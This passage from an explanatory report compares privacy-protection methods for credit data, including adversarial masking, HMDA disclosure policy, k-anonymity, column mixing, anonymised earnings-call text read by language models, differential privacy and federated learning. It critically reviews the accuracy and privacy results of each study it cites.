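*PCAL* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to prevent this, describes software that would alter an applicant's data before the bank received them. One neural network masked the data, and a second tried to predict the loan decision from the masked data. Five other networks, the attackers, tried to recover the applicant's income and account balance. Training rewarded the masking network when the loan prediction was right and penalised it when the attackers succeeded. The researchers then tested it against eight new attackers, on 50,000 bank loans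 and on 890,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club. The table gives the share of the variation in the hidden values that the best of the eight could explain.

| Data the bank receives | Accuracy of loan decisions | Recovered, bank loans | Recovered, Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Income and balance deleted | 77.1% | 68% | 48% |
| Columns related to them deleted too | 57.4% | 38% | 17% |
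| Masked by PCAL | 95.3% | 39% | 19% |

Deleting income and balance did little to hide them. On the bank loans, an attacker could still explain about two-thirds of their variation from the remaining columns. PCAL hid them about as well as deleting every related column did, apparently with a small loss of accuracy.

However, the accuracy figures are doubtful. Zheng and colleagues report the same four numbers for both datasets, to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the accuracy on at least one dataset is unknown. They also report only plain accuracy, not AUC or calibration. PCAL does not guarantee privacy, since its masking withstood eight attackers but another might succeed.

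Differential privacy would not help Ben here, because the model may still learn how much people with his debts usually earn.

### Withholding credit scores from public mortgage data

Fear of linkage attacks has shaped American policy on mortgage data. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to report their mortgage business, partly so that the public can look for discrimination. Since 1991 regulators have published the records loan by loan, without names. Public real estate records do contain names, and they often show the lender and some of the loan's terms, so an outsider can try to match the two sets of records.

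Anonymised borrowers can often be matched to public records. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) cites Federal Reserve researchers who found in 2005 that over 90% of the loan records were unique, meaning the lender had reported only one loan of that amount in that census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. In 2017 the economist Anthony Yezer matched 72% of one lender's borrowers in a single tract to public records.

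The risk of identifying borrowers grew when a 2015 rule required lenders to report more, including applicants' credit scores. The CFPB decided to alter a column if the privacy risk of publishing it outweighed the benefit to the public. It withheld credit scores, property addresses, exact dates and automated underwriting results. It grouped ages into ten-year bands and loan amounts into steps of $10,000 instead of $1,000, and published only ranges for very low and very high debt-to-income ratios. It still published the lender's name and the census tract because nobody can check a lender's record in a neighbourhood without them, although both make borrowers much easier to identify.

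Withholding credit scores from the public file makes it harder to check lenders for discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 18% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants with the same incomes, debts and loan sizes, and says the Black applicants had lower credit scores. A journalist or community group cannot use the file to tell whether that is true, and a lender that treats everyone alike cannot use it to prove that it does. The CFPB acknowledges that information about creditworthiness helps users compare similar applicants, but it also feared that publishing low scores would help scammers find people vulnerable to debt relief scams.

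Datta and colleagues write that fear of re-identification "has banned the collection of credit scores", and that this lets racial discrimination continue. The regulator's text contradicts the first claim. Lenders still report scores to the government, except for small banks and credit unions that a 2018 law exempted from many of the newer fields. Only the public copy of the data omits the scores. Supervisors can therefore check for discrimination using scores that outsiders don't have.

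It is hard to know whether withholding credit scores gave the public enough privacy to justify the decision. The CFPB knew of no case since 1991 in which anyone had re-identified borrowers in the data for harmful purposes. That is weak evidence of safety, because a person who looks up a neighbour's mortgage has no reason to report it, and the earlier files contained no scores. Publishing scores in bands, as the CFPB did with ages, would have let outsiders make rough comparisons.

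### Which methods protect borrowers

Deleting names and rounding values to fixed ranges prevent somebody who knows nothing about Anna from identifying her record, but they don't stop a bureau or a retailer that holds other records on her. If the lender plans to send the file to such a firm, a small loss of accuracy is therefore not a good reason to use either method.

k-anonymity does better for a loan file with few columns, provided that the lender is generous in deciding what outsiders might know, checks for groups in which everybody defaulted, and does not release the file again with different groupings. Cohen warns that several k-anonymous files can expose people when somebody combines them. For bank transactions it offers little.

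Federated learning and encryption hide borrowers' records, but the finished model is much the same as one trained on pooled records, so an attacker who can query it may still infer whose records were used. Synthetic records carry a similar risk if the model that generates them has memorised real borrowers' records. Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that limits what the output reveals about any one borrower, and the limit is meaningful only when the privacy parameter ε is small. A lender that shares neither its data nor its model can rely on access controls instead, if it trusts its staff.

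## Accuracy after grouping or masking values

k-anonymity protects a simple loan file by making borrowers look alike, but a credit model has to tell them apart. The two aims conflict only where the blurred details help to predict default. A lender can therefore sometimes group its records at almost no cost, and at other times lose most of what it wanted to learn from them.

### Six borrowers in two groups

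Suppose a lender has six past borrowers who all took the same loan, with repayments of 600 a month. Outsiders might know a borrower's age and income, but not whether that person repaid.

| Borrower | Age | Monthly income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34 | 1,900 | Defaulted |
| Carl | 36 | 2,100 | Repaid |
| Dina | 38 | 2,300 | Defaulted |
| Eva | 45 | 2,900 | Repaid |
| Farid | 49 | 3,100 | Repaid |
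| Grace | 53 | 3,300 | Repaid |

With *k* = 3, at least three people must share every combination of age and income in the file. At the moment each combination belongs to one person. The lender can generalise the data by replacing exact values with ranges. Anna, Carl and Dina would all become "aged 30–39, earning 1,500–2,499", and Eva, Farid and Grace would become "aged 40–55, earning 2,500–3,499". Or it can replace each value with the group's average, which is called microaggregation. Anna, Carl and Dina would all be recorded as 36 and earning 2,100, and Eva, Farid and Grace as 49 and earning 3,100. If a seventh borrower were 71 and earned 9,000, any group with this person in it would need very wide ranges, so the lender might suppress the record by deleting it or blanking out the age and income.

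A common measure of information loss divides the sum of the squared differences between the old and new values by the sum of the squared differences between the old values and their average. For the six incomes, microaggregation gives 160,000 divided by 1,660,000, a loss of about 10%.

Even a small loss of detail can matter if it affects values near a decision limit. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the lender could have avoided defaults by capping repayments at 30% of income. A borrower paying 600 a month would need to earn at least 2,000. In the original file the rule refuses Anna, whose repayments take 31.6% of her income and who defaulted, and accepts Carl, whose repayments take 28.6% and who repaid. After microaggregation both earn 2,100, so the rule appears to refuse nobody. After generalising, the analyst knows only that both earn between 1,500 and 2,499, a range that includes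 the 2,000 limit. A model trained on either version must give Anna and Carl the same PD. The lender could keep the rule usable by starting a new range at 2,000, but only Anna earns less than that, so she would be alone in her group.

A second rule, l-diversity, prevents groups in which everybody had the same outcome, as Eva, Farid and Grace did. It requires each group to contain at least *l* different values of the sensitive column, here the outcome. With *l* = 2, each group needs a defaulter and a repayer. The file has only two defaulters, so each group of three must contain exactly one, which makes the default rate one in three in both groups. If Dina and Eva swap groups, the loss of information about income rises from 10% to 67%, and the file no longer gives any sign that people on low incomes default more often.

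With larger groups, the rule removes less useful information but also protects privacy less. A group of 49 defaulters and one repayer satisfies it, although an outsider could be almost certain that any given member had defaulted.

### Tests on credit records

Stecking and Schebesch (2015) applied microaggregation to the personal details of credit clients and trained support vector machines on the anonymised records. These models look for the boundary that best separates good borrowers from bad ones. The researchers compared them with models trained on the original records to see how much anonymising reduced accuracy, if at all.

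In *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application*, Wei, Benson and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison on a set of 1,000 German loans. They blurred three of its twenty columns: age, job and personal status, which combines sex and marital status. One method was ordinary microaggregation, with *k* between 5 and 20. Another was their own software, which looks for groupings that lose little information while keeping the sensitive columns well mixed within each group. On its strictest setting, the software sorted the borrowers into only four groups.

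The researchers split the data at random 100 times and trained six kinds of model each time. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the cases a model picks out that are right with the share of the real cases it finds. They also measured how much each column contributed to the splits in a decision tree. The table gives results for microaggregation at each *k*, and for their own method with four groups and *k* = 20.

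| | Original | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 15 | *k* = 20 | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different combinations of the three columns | 310 | 149 | 90 | 63 | 49 | 4 |
| F1, logistic regression | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| F1, random forest | 0.838 | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Importance of loan amount | 20.6% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 17.1% | 21.9% |
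| Importance of age | 8.2% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Importance of personal status | 5.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Importance of job | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

Neither logistic regression nor the random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost more than 0.007 in F1 score, and Wei and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm prediction. This is hard to judge from F1. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 were good risks, and scores this high almost certainly refer to finding those 700. Approving everybody would find every good borrower and be right 70% of the time, giving an F1 of 0.82, which is higher than logistic regression scored on the original data. A lender therefore cannot learn much from F1 about what it loses by anonymising, especially when each bad loan costs five times as much as a wrongful refusal. The AUC or the default rate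 among accepted borrowers would have been a better test.

The protection was also narrow. The three blurred columns accounted for about 17% of the tree's feature importance, so a lender might have lost little by deleting them. Loan amount stayed exact, so Anna's neighbour could still use it to find her. The researchers tried to keep values mixed within each group for checking and savings accounts but not for the outcome, so a group made up entirely of bad risks would have passed the test.

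The ranking of important columns changed, but not steadily with *k*. Age kept an importance of between 8% and 9% as *k* rose from 5 to 20. Its importance fell sharply only when the software reduced everyone to four groups, and job then had no importance at all. Unblurred columns also changed rank. At *k* = 15, the length of the loan rose from fourth place to second and its purpose fell from third to sixth. Some of this is probably chance, because small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. But a lender that must tell applicants why it refused them should be uneasy about two models with the same score that rank the reasons differently.

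Software may also produce groups smaller than the *k* that the lender sets. In a looser setting with 30 groups and a *k* of 20, Wei and colleagues' method left 31 borrowers in groups of ten or fewer. Its search penalises groups that are too small but does not rule them out, so a lender should count the members of each group before releasing the file.

Grouping at the same *k* loses less information in a larger file, because each person has closer neighbours to be grouped with. At *k* = 20, microaggregation lost 5.5% of the information in the blurred columns of the German data but only 0.45% in those of about 45,000 American census records, although the researchers blurred a slightly different set of columns there. Heavy grouping did make predictions on the census data worse. When Wei and colleagues used four groups, the F1 of a random forest that picked out people earning more than $50,000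 fell from 0.679 to 0.660.

These experiments also differ from lending because Wei and colleagues both trained and tested their models on blurred records. A lender that trains on blurred records still sees Ben's exact age and income when he applies. That could make its model more accurate, because it receives better information about him, or less accurate, because it was never trained on exact values.

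### Losses that come in jumps

In *k-Anonymity in Practice*, Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test. They kept only the outcome to predict and the columns that an outsider might know, so the software blurred every input to the model. They combined four grouping algorithms, four kinds of model and four public datasets, with *k* from 2 to 100. The datasets covered census incomes, Californian housing, contraceptive choices and breast scans, so the results show how grouping affects accuracy in general, but not how much accuracy a lender would lose.

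Accuracy usually fell as *k* rose, but by very different amounts. On the census data, three of the four algorithms lost little accuracy even at *k* = 100. On 830 breast scans, two of the four lost between 18% and 58% of their F1 when *k* was 59 or higher. Models built from many decision trees, including gradient boosting, generally lost the least accuracy.

The Mondrian algorithm gave the steadiest results. It starts with everybody in one group, finds the column whose values are most spread out and cuts the group in two at the median. It repeats this within each part until another cut would leave a group with fewer than *k* people. On the six borrowers above, it would make a single cut, between Dina and Eva. Another algorithm, Optimal Lattice Anonymization, applies the same degree of blurring to a whole column and may delete a few unusual records. Its results varied far more.

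The jumps occurred when an algorithm removed a column that mattered for prediction. In the housing data, Mondrian's F1 declined gradually up to *k* = 78, then dropped by as much as 17% at *k* = 79 because the algorithm had blurred latitude completely. In the census data, the largest drop for Optimal Lattice Anonymization came at *k* = 85, when it erased marital status, the column most closely related to income. Without such a column, the remaining groups contain a mixture of outcomes that no model can separate.

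This is awkward for lenders, because the columns that predict default best include missed payments and existing debts, which a credit bureau or another lender already knows. A lender that plans to send its file to such a firm has to treat these columns as identifying details and group or mask them too. If the recipient knows only ages and postcodes, the lender can leave them exact. Many groupings reach the same *k*, so Slijepčević and colleagues recommend choosing among them by how well a model predicts from the grouped data. The usual measures of lost information can mislead, as Anna and Carl's 10% did. A lender that follows this advice should check the result on records it did not use to choose the grouping.

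Small decisions about how to store grouped values can matter as much as *k*. In their early experiments, the researchers stored age ranges as text, and the software treated each range as a separate category with no order. Accuracy was poor at small *k* and, oddly, improved as *k* rose, which left fewer categories. Replacing each range with its average fixed the problem.

Microaggregation gave contradictory results. An earlier study had found no significant loss of accuracy, but when Slijepčević and colleagues ran a public microaggregation program on the census data, accuracy fell quickly over the first 20 values of *k*, almost to the level of always guessing the more common answer. They could not reproduce the earlier study's settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Wei and colleagues found much smaller losses on data from the same census, but they left most columns unchanged.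 The loss also varied in later work that they review. In 2022, Oprescu and co-authors reported that accuracy barely fell on larger and more complex datasets, while Pitoglou and co-authors found that the loss on hospital records depended heavily on which columns they blurred.

### Renaming and mixing columns

Some lenders and competition organisers hide what the columns mean but leave the values exact, for example by renaming "Monthly income" to "V7". This doesn't reduce the accuracy of an ordinary model, because logistic regression and gradient boosting use only the values. The trained model will have the same weights or trees and give every applicant the same PD.

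Renaming the columns limits what an analyst can do, however. An analyst who doesn't know which columns hold debt and income cannot calculate the ratio of debt to income, which is often a better predictor than either alone. The analyst also cannot require that an extra missed payment never lower the estimated risk, or notice that V12 is a sum recovered after default and remove it. Renaming gives borrowers little privacy, because a column of whole numbers between 18 and 90 is probably age, and Anna's row is still unique.

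Mixing hides more. A common technique, principal component analysis, replaces the original columns with weighted sums of all of them. Suppose a lender measures income and debt in standard deviations from the average and publishes two mixed columns instead:

M1 = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt

M2 = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt

An applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average and whose debt is one standard deviation above has an M1 of 0.2 and an M2 of −1.4. Suppose the lender's logistic regression on the original columns adds 1.4 to this applicant's risk score, 0.5 for the low income and 0.9 for the high debt. A logistic regression trained on M1 and M2 adds the same total, because anyone can recover income and debt exactly from the two mixed columns, but it splits that total into 0.08 for M1 and 1.32 for M2.

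If a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because M2 was too low, the applicant cannot understand or act on that reason. To give a usable one, someone has to translate the scores back using the mixing weights, and anyone who holds those weights can also undo the masking. Mixed data are therefore better described as pseudonymised than as anonymised. If the lender destroys the weights so that nobody can undo the masking, it can no longer explain the refusal.

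Mixing can also reduce accuracy. People who mix columns often keep only the components that vary most, but a component that varies little may still predict default. Even when all the components are kept, decision trees need more data. A tree can express "income below 2,000" as one cut in the original columns, but that boundary is diagonal in the mixed columns, so the tree needs many small cuts to approximate it.

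Unlike ordinary models, language models use the variable names. A model trained on millions of pages about lending associates "missed payments" with risk before it is given any loan data. If the lender asks it to assess an applicant without providing any past loans, and the table shows only that V7 is 3, the model cannot tell whether 3 is good or bad. Given enough past loans, it could work this out from the outcomes, as an ordinary model does. Renaming should therefore reduce accuracy most when a lender has few past loans of its own, which is also when language models look most attractive.

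### Masked text and company downgrades

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured a loss of this kind in text about companies. Researchers in finance often hide company names from language models to try to stop them from remembering the past events they are asked to predict, rather than to protect anyone's privacy. Wu and colleagues suspected that this also removes information the models need. If a struggling retailer announces 10,000 redundancies, it is probably in deeper trouble, whereas a profitable technology company may just be cutting costs. With the name and the number masked, the two announcements look the same.

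The study used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from November 2023 to December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. The model was trained on text up to October 2023, so it could not have memorised later events. It repeated the task on two anonymised versions of each transcript. In one, software had replaced names, places, dates and figures with placeholders. In the other, GPT-4o-mini had masked the identifying details and rewritten the text whenever a test showed that the company or the date was still recognisable.

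| Version of the transcript | Company names the model could still guess | Rise in the chance of a downgrade when the model's estimate rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.1 points |
| Placeholders | 67% | 4.7 points |
| Masked and rewritten | 9% | 4.9 points |

Anonymising weakened the link between the estimate and the outcome by about a fifth. When Wu and colleagues put the original and anonymised estimates into one regression, the anonymised estimate added nothing detectable. The rewritten version hid companies far better than the placeholders did and lost no more accuracy, so accuracy does not seem to simply fall as protection gets stronger.

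They then restored one kind of detail at a time in the placeholder version. Restoring only the figures and dates brought the link back to 5.8 points, as did restoring only the names of companies and people. Restoring only the places brought it to 4.9 points.

To explain the loss, the researchers asked the model to score ten of S&P's own risk factors and quote a passage in support of each score. They attributed about 40% of the loss to the model citing different passages or none, and about 60% to its reading the same passage differently. The model tended to be more pessimistic with placeholders, and its scores for factors such as cash flow and liquidity rose by three to four percentage points on average. A lender could correct this average shift by recalibrating, but that would not restore the model's ability to distinguish between companies.

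The pattern held for two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, though with GPT-4o the anonymised estimate may have kept a little information of its own. All three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones might cope better with missing context and also be better at guessing which company they are reading about. The loss also varied with the task. When the model's judgement of a call's tone was used to explain the company's share price reaction, anonymising weakened the link by only about 6%.

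The experiment cannot show how much accuracy a consumer lender would lose, because its companies were large enough to have an S&P rating and a downgrade is an agency's opinion, not a missed payment. A company's name is useful because the model was trained on text about the company. The model should have no such information about Anna, and if her name did change its estimate, the most likely reason is that the name hints at her sex or ethnic origin. Hiding consumers' names should therefore not remove any information that a lender may legitimately use.

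The finding about figures probably applies to credit decisions too, since a consumer's income and debts play a similar role to a company's revenue in an earnings call. Masking every number in a loan application as a precaution would remove most of what the lender needs. Bank statements are harder to mask because they contain many other organisations' names. If a placeholder replaces the payee, a payment to a betting company looks the same as one to a supermarket, and the lender loses a possible warning sign. However, the placeholder also hides pharmacy payments that might reveal an illness.

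## Accuracy after adding noise to training

Differential privacy, unlike grouping, protects borrowers no matter what outsiders already know. How much accuracy the lender loses depends mostly on where it adds the noise. Noise that hardly affects an average over thousands of borrowers would noticeably distort one person's income.

The full definition adds a small number, δ, to the strict limit given earlier. For any two files, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and for every set of possible results,

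P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ.

Many ways of training models need a positive δ, which allows the privacy guarantee to fail in rare cases. This δ has to be very small, because a lender could publish the complete record of one borrower picked at random from 10,000 and still satisfy the guarantee with a δ of 1 in 10,000. Amed and colleagues note that researchers often keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

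### From an average to a single income

Suppose a lender wants to publish the average income of 10,000 borrowers and counts any income above 100,000 as 100,000. Replacing one borrower can change the total by at most 100,000, and so the average by at most 10. This maximum change is the sensitivity of the calculation. The usual method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number whose typical size, or scale, is

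scale = sensitivity / ε.

At an ε of 1 the scale is 10. The random number is equally likely to be negative or positive, and is within 30 of zero 95% of the time. The chance of drawing a given number falls by a factor of e for every 10 units away from zero. Two files that differ only in Anna's record have averages at most 10 apart, so any published figure is at most e times as likely with one file as with the other, which is what an ε of 1 requires.

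The lender loses almost no accuracy. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, the average income of 10,000 borrowers typically differs by chance from the average of all similar people by about 200, so adding noise of 10 barely increases the error.

Hiding Ben's income from the model that scores him takes much more noise than hiding it in an average. Replacing Ben with another applicant can change the figure by as much as 100,000, so at the same ε the noise has a scale of 100,000. Half the time it will exceed 69,000 in either direction. If Ben earns 24,000, the lender might record 93,000 or minus 45,000. If the lender adds this noise to each of 10,000 incomes and then averages them, the result is still roughly right, but its error of about 1,400 is a hundred times the error from adding noise once to the average. Averaging also can't help when the lender decides on Ben's loan, because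 that decision depends on his own income. Private training therefore protects only the past borrowers and leaves applicants' data exact.

*Access Denied* (2025), a study of how to audit algorithms, added noise to counts of a system's right and wrong decisions. It also found that the counts could tolerate more noise when they covered more people. An auditor could rely on the noisy counts at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at 0.05 with more than 5,000.

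Every published result uses up part of the privacy budget. If the lender publishes 50 averages and wants their ε values to add up to 1, each average gets an ε of 0.02, and the noise scale for average income rises from 10 to 500. Further calculations on a published result use none of the budget, so a lender can score any number of applicants with one privately trained model.

### Noise in the records themselves

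The "BankCo" example published by the ICO adds noise to each person's record, which reduces accuracy more than other methods that give the same privacy. The case study gives no ε, but it lists five records and the range within which each noisy value should fall. The table compares that noise with the noise needed for a total ε of 1, split equally across the five columns. The comparison assumes that the listed ranges cover 95% of cases and that everyone's values in the file fall within the range spanned by these five people.

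| | Lowest to highest among the five | BankCo's noise, either side | Noise for ε = 1, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.3 to 30.1 | 1 | 87 |
| Income | 63,000 to 90,000 | 5,000 | 405,000 |
| Assets | 245,000 to 395,000 | 25,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Debts | 45,000 to 74,000 | 5,000 | 435,000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.05 |

BankCo's noise is at least 80 times too small in every column. If all of it came from the Laplace mechanism, ε would be about 90, which is too large to limit privacy loss in practice. Most of the noise is normally distributed instead, but that does not change the comparison much. A real file would contain a wider range of people and need even more noise.

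Relative to the size of the noise, each of the five noisy records that the ICO prints is still closest to the person it came from, so someone who knew these people's finances could identify them all. The ICO does say that such a small dataset would need much more noise to be differentially private, and a larger file would contain more people who resemble each other. Even so, the privacy of BankCo's borrowers would depend mainly on the controls over who may enter its secure system.

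Adding enough noise to the training records can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Secure Bank Loan Prediction System*, Hossain, Mamun and colleagues (2025) used 614 loan applications to predict whether the lender had approved each one. They created artificial refusals until both outcomes were equally common, which gave 844 rows, and then added noise to the training rows. The best accuracy was 85.6% without noise and 62.3% with Laplace noise at an ε of 2. Guessing would score 50%.

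Hossain and colleagues also report 81.3% with normally distributed noise at an ε of 1.5, which would be a small loss. But by the paper's formula, that noise should have a standard deviation more than four times that of the Laplace noise for the same sensitivity. More noise should not produce a much better model, so the 81.3% probably comes from noise that was too weak for the stated ε. They also created the artificial refusals before setting aside the test rows. Some test rows may therefore closely resemble training rows, which would inflate every figure, including the one without noise.

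### Training with clipped and noisy steps

A lender gets a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy by adding noise during training. Software trains a logistic regression or a neural network in many small steps. For each past borrower in a batch, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each model weight should change to predict that borrower's outcome better. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in that direction. Nothing limits the size of one person's gradient, and a borrower with a spotless file who defaults can have a very large one.

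Private gradient descent first clips each borrower's gradient, shrinking it to a set limit if it is longer. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits how much any borrower can contribute. The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise to each number in the sum, and divides by the batch size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the error in each number is about 0.001 for a batch of 1,000 borrowers and about 0.03 for a batch of 32. Clipping can reduce accuracy even without noise, because it most restricts the borrowers whose outcomes the model predicted worst.

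Each step uses some of the budget, so the software has to keep count. Let *q* be the share of the file in each batch, *R* the number of steps and σ the noise as a multiple of the clipping limit. When *q* is small, the method that Amed and colleagues describe comes to roughly

ε = *a* + 2√(*a* × ln(1/δ)), where *a* = *Rq*²/(2σ²).

When each batch contains 1% of the file and training runs for 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 1 in 100,000, ε is about 1.2. Halving the noise raises ε to about 2.5. ε stays this low because each borrower's record is used in only about one step in a hundred, and nobody outside knows which steps.

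Choosing the training settings also uses some of the privacy budget. If a lender tries several step sizes on its borrowers' data and keeps the best, the choice itself reveals something about them. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this privacy loss. It measures privacy with μ, which, like ε, is smaller when protection is stronger. An attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether Anna's record was in the training data can be right at most 58% of the time when μ is 0.4 and 79% when it is 1.6. The squares of μ for each step add up to the square of the total, so a lender that uses half of the total μ to find the step size has 87% of it left for the final training run.

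Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested private logistic regression and a small private neural network on 33 public tables from many fields, each with up to 100,000 rows. They compared both with PrivTab, a tabular foundation model they had trained with the noise built in. PrivTab predicted better at strong and moderate levels of privacy, and the neural network caught up only when privacy was weak. PrivTab's lead over the neural network was largest on small tables. It also took about 10 milliseconds to fit, while the others took minutes. Some of the accuracy that lenders lose with conventional private training is therefore avoidable because it comes from the method, but these results do not show how much a credit model could recover.

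The same tests showed a privacy risk in ordinary tabular foundation models. TabPFN-3, which ranked borrowers best in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, keeps the lender's past loans available while it scores applicants. On a set of health records, Alrawajfeh and colleagues could tell from the model's predictions alone, with almost 100% accuracy, whether the most exposed person was among its examples. A lender that adopts such a model for its better ranking may expose its past borrowers more than before.

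### Private trees

Decision trees need a different method. The usual training algorithm searches the borrowers' data for the split that best separates good loans from bad ones, then searches again within each part. Each search uses some of the privacy budget, so a small budget makes the splits very noisy. A common alternative is to choose the splits at random and use the borrowers' data only to label the final groups, called leaves.

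Noise with a scale of 1 hardly changes the counts in a decision tree leaf with 40 repayers and 10 defaulters, but it could easily reverse the majority in a leaf with two repayers and one defaulter. Deep trees have many such small leaves, while shallow trees group very different borrowers together.

*Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) grows deep random trees, then uses noisy counts to cut back branches that hold too few people. A single tree can split only groups of at least about 58 people at an ε of 1, or 494 at 0.1. The trees in a forest share the privacy budget, so their groups must be larger. A lender could learn something specific about borrowers with two missed payments and a new job only if it had enough of them. On five prediction tasks with census data, the method was more accurate than earlier private forests at every ε from 0.5 to 8. It was often more accurate than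 an ordinary single tree but remained less accurate than an ordinary forest.

Lebeda and colleagues also found privacy errors in more than ten papers on private forests. Some published results that seem to show privacy with little loss of accuracy therefore come from methods that protected people less than the papers stated. Such errors are hard for outsiders to notice because the model just looks more accurate.

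Gradient boosting is harder to make private than a random forest because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so one borrower can influence all of them. The version that Pena tested drops borrowers with very large gradients and limits the values in the leaves. It also trains some trees on sets with no borrowers in common, so each of those trees can use the full privacy budget but is trained on fewer people.

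### Pena's test on home-equity credit

This method did best when Pena compared private models on three datasets. The first held 10,460 American applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 columns, mostly on the applicant's financial history, and was used to predict repayment within two years. The second held 48,842 census records, used to predict income. The third held invented records of 1,000 people, who defaulted whenever their salary was below 35,000. Pena trained private boosted trees, a private random forest and a private logistic regression at 20 values of ε between 0.1 and 10, and repeated the tree models 100 times to average out the randomness of the noise. Pena compared the private models with LightGBM, a widely used program for ordinary gradient boosting.

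On the home-equity data, the private boosted trees were 0.02 to 0.03 less accurate than LightGBM when ε was above 4, which is 20 to 30 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants. The private logistic regression worked better on this dataset than on the other two, which had more categorical columns.

The noise may explain little of the accuracy gap. Pena also ran the private trees with an ε of a billion, which adds effectively no noise, and the ordinary private runs were just as accurate. The gap would then come mostly from the difference between a program designed for privacy and one designed for accuracy, and a lender could not close it by choosing a larger ε.

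An ε of 4 is weak protection. Under the strict guarantee, an attacker who starts with even odds could be right up to 98% of the time about whether Anna's record was used. Pena thought the boosted trees performed well at an ε as low as 0.16, but gave the exact gap on the credit data only for values above 4.

Pena did not tune any of the models. Tuning would probably help LightGBM and the private trees by different amounts, so a lender that tuned them could see a larger or smaller gap. About half the people in the home-equity data repaid badly, far more than in most lenders' files, and accuracy at a standard setting does not show how many decisions would change near a real cut-off. Lebeda and colleagues report a known privacy bug in the original code for the private random forest. If Pena used that code, the forest's true ε was higher than stated, though this would not affect the boosted trees.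 On these datasets, Pena found few groups of people who lost far more accuracy than the rest.

### Federated training on consumer and business loans

In federated learning, each lender trains the shared model on its own loans and sends the new weights to a central server. The server averages them, giving lenders with more loans more influence, and returns the result for another round. If three lenders with 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 loans arrive at weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for missed payments, the server sends back 0.46. An attacker may still learn about borrowers from the weights, so the lenders also need to add noise.

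Amed and colleagues simulated this with three public sets of loans: 1.66 million from LendingClub, an American online lender; 753,000 guaranteed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA); and 219,000 from Bondora, a European lender. They treated each American state or European country as a separate lender. A neural network predicted the chance of default in each period of the loan. They scored it by the concordance index, which resembles the AUC but measures how often the model predicted a higher risk for whichever of two borrowers defaulted earlier.

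| Concordance index | No noise | Standard noise | Bayesian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, pooled data | 0.674 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
| LendingClub, federated | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.638 |
| SBA, pooled data | 0.748 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| SBA, federated | 0.738 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Bondora, pooled data | 0.610 | 0.576 | 0.550 |
| Bondora, federated | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.582 |

Federated training alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.01, far less than adding noise did. On pooled LendingClub data, standard noise removed 0.064 of the model's 0.174 advantage over guessing, or more than a third. In federated training, it removed about a fifth, probably because the errors that noise causes in different states partly cancel out when the server averages the weights.

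Amed and colleagues also tested the models on LendingClub loans from 2017, made after those in the training data. Federated training ranked these loans as well as pooled training did, but its predicted probabilities were much worse. The Brier score, averaged over the life of the loan, was 0.054 for pooled training without noise, 0.131 for federated training without noise, and between 0.125 and 0.139 for every version with noise. A lender that used the federated models' probabilities for pricing would need to recalibrate them first. The study's calibration checks used loans from the same years as the training data.

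It is impossible to say how much privacy was gained for these losses, because Amed and colleagues set four targets for ε (0.5, 1, 2 and 10) but do not state which produced the results in the table. A drop from 0.674 to 0.610 would be a reasonable trade-off at an ε of 0.5 and a very poor one at 10. Their δ was 1 in 100,000, about ten times one divided by the 978,000 loans in the pooled LendingClub training data, so it breaks the rule of thumb they quote.

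The Bayesian figures come with a different guarantee from standard differential privacy, which holds for any two files that differ in one record, however unusual that record is. Bayesian differential privacy assumes that the changed record comes from the same population as the others. It estimates from samples how much a typical change of record would alter the gradients, and calculates the privacy loss from that estimate. As Amed and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee holds on average or with high probability. It is weakest for unusual borrowers, such as someone who defaults despite a spotless file, and they are probably also the easiest for attackers to detect.

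An ε of 1 therefore means weaker privacy protection under the Bayesian definition than under the standard one. The Bayesian method's lead of 0.005 in federated training on LendingClub does not show that it is the better method, because its protection is weaker and the lead is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Why the studies disagree

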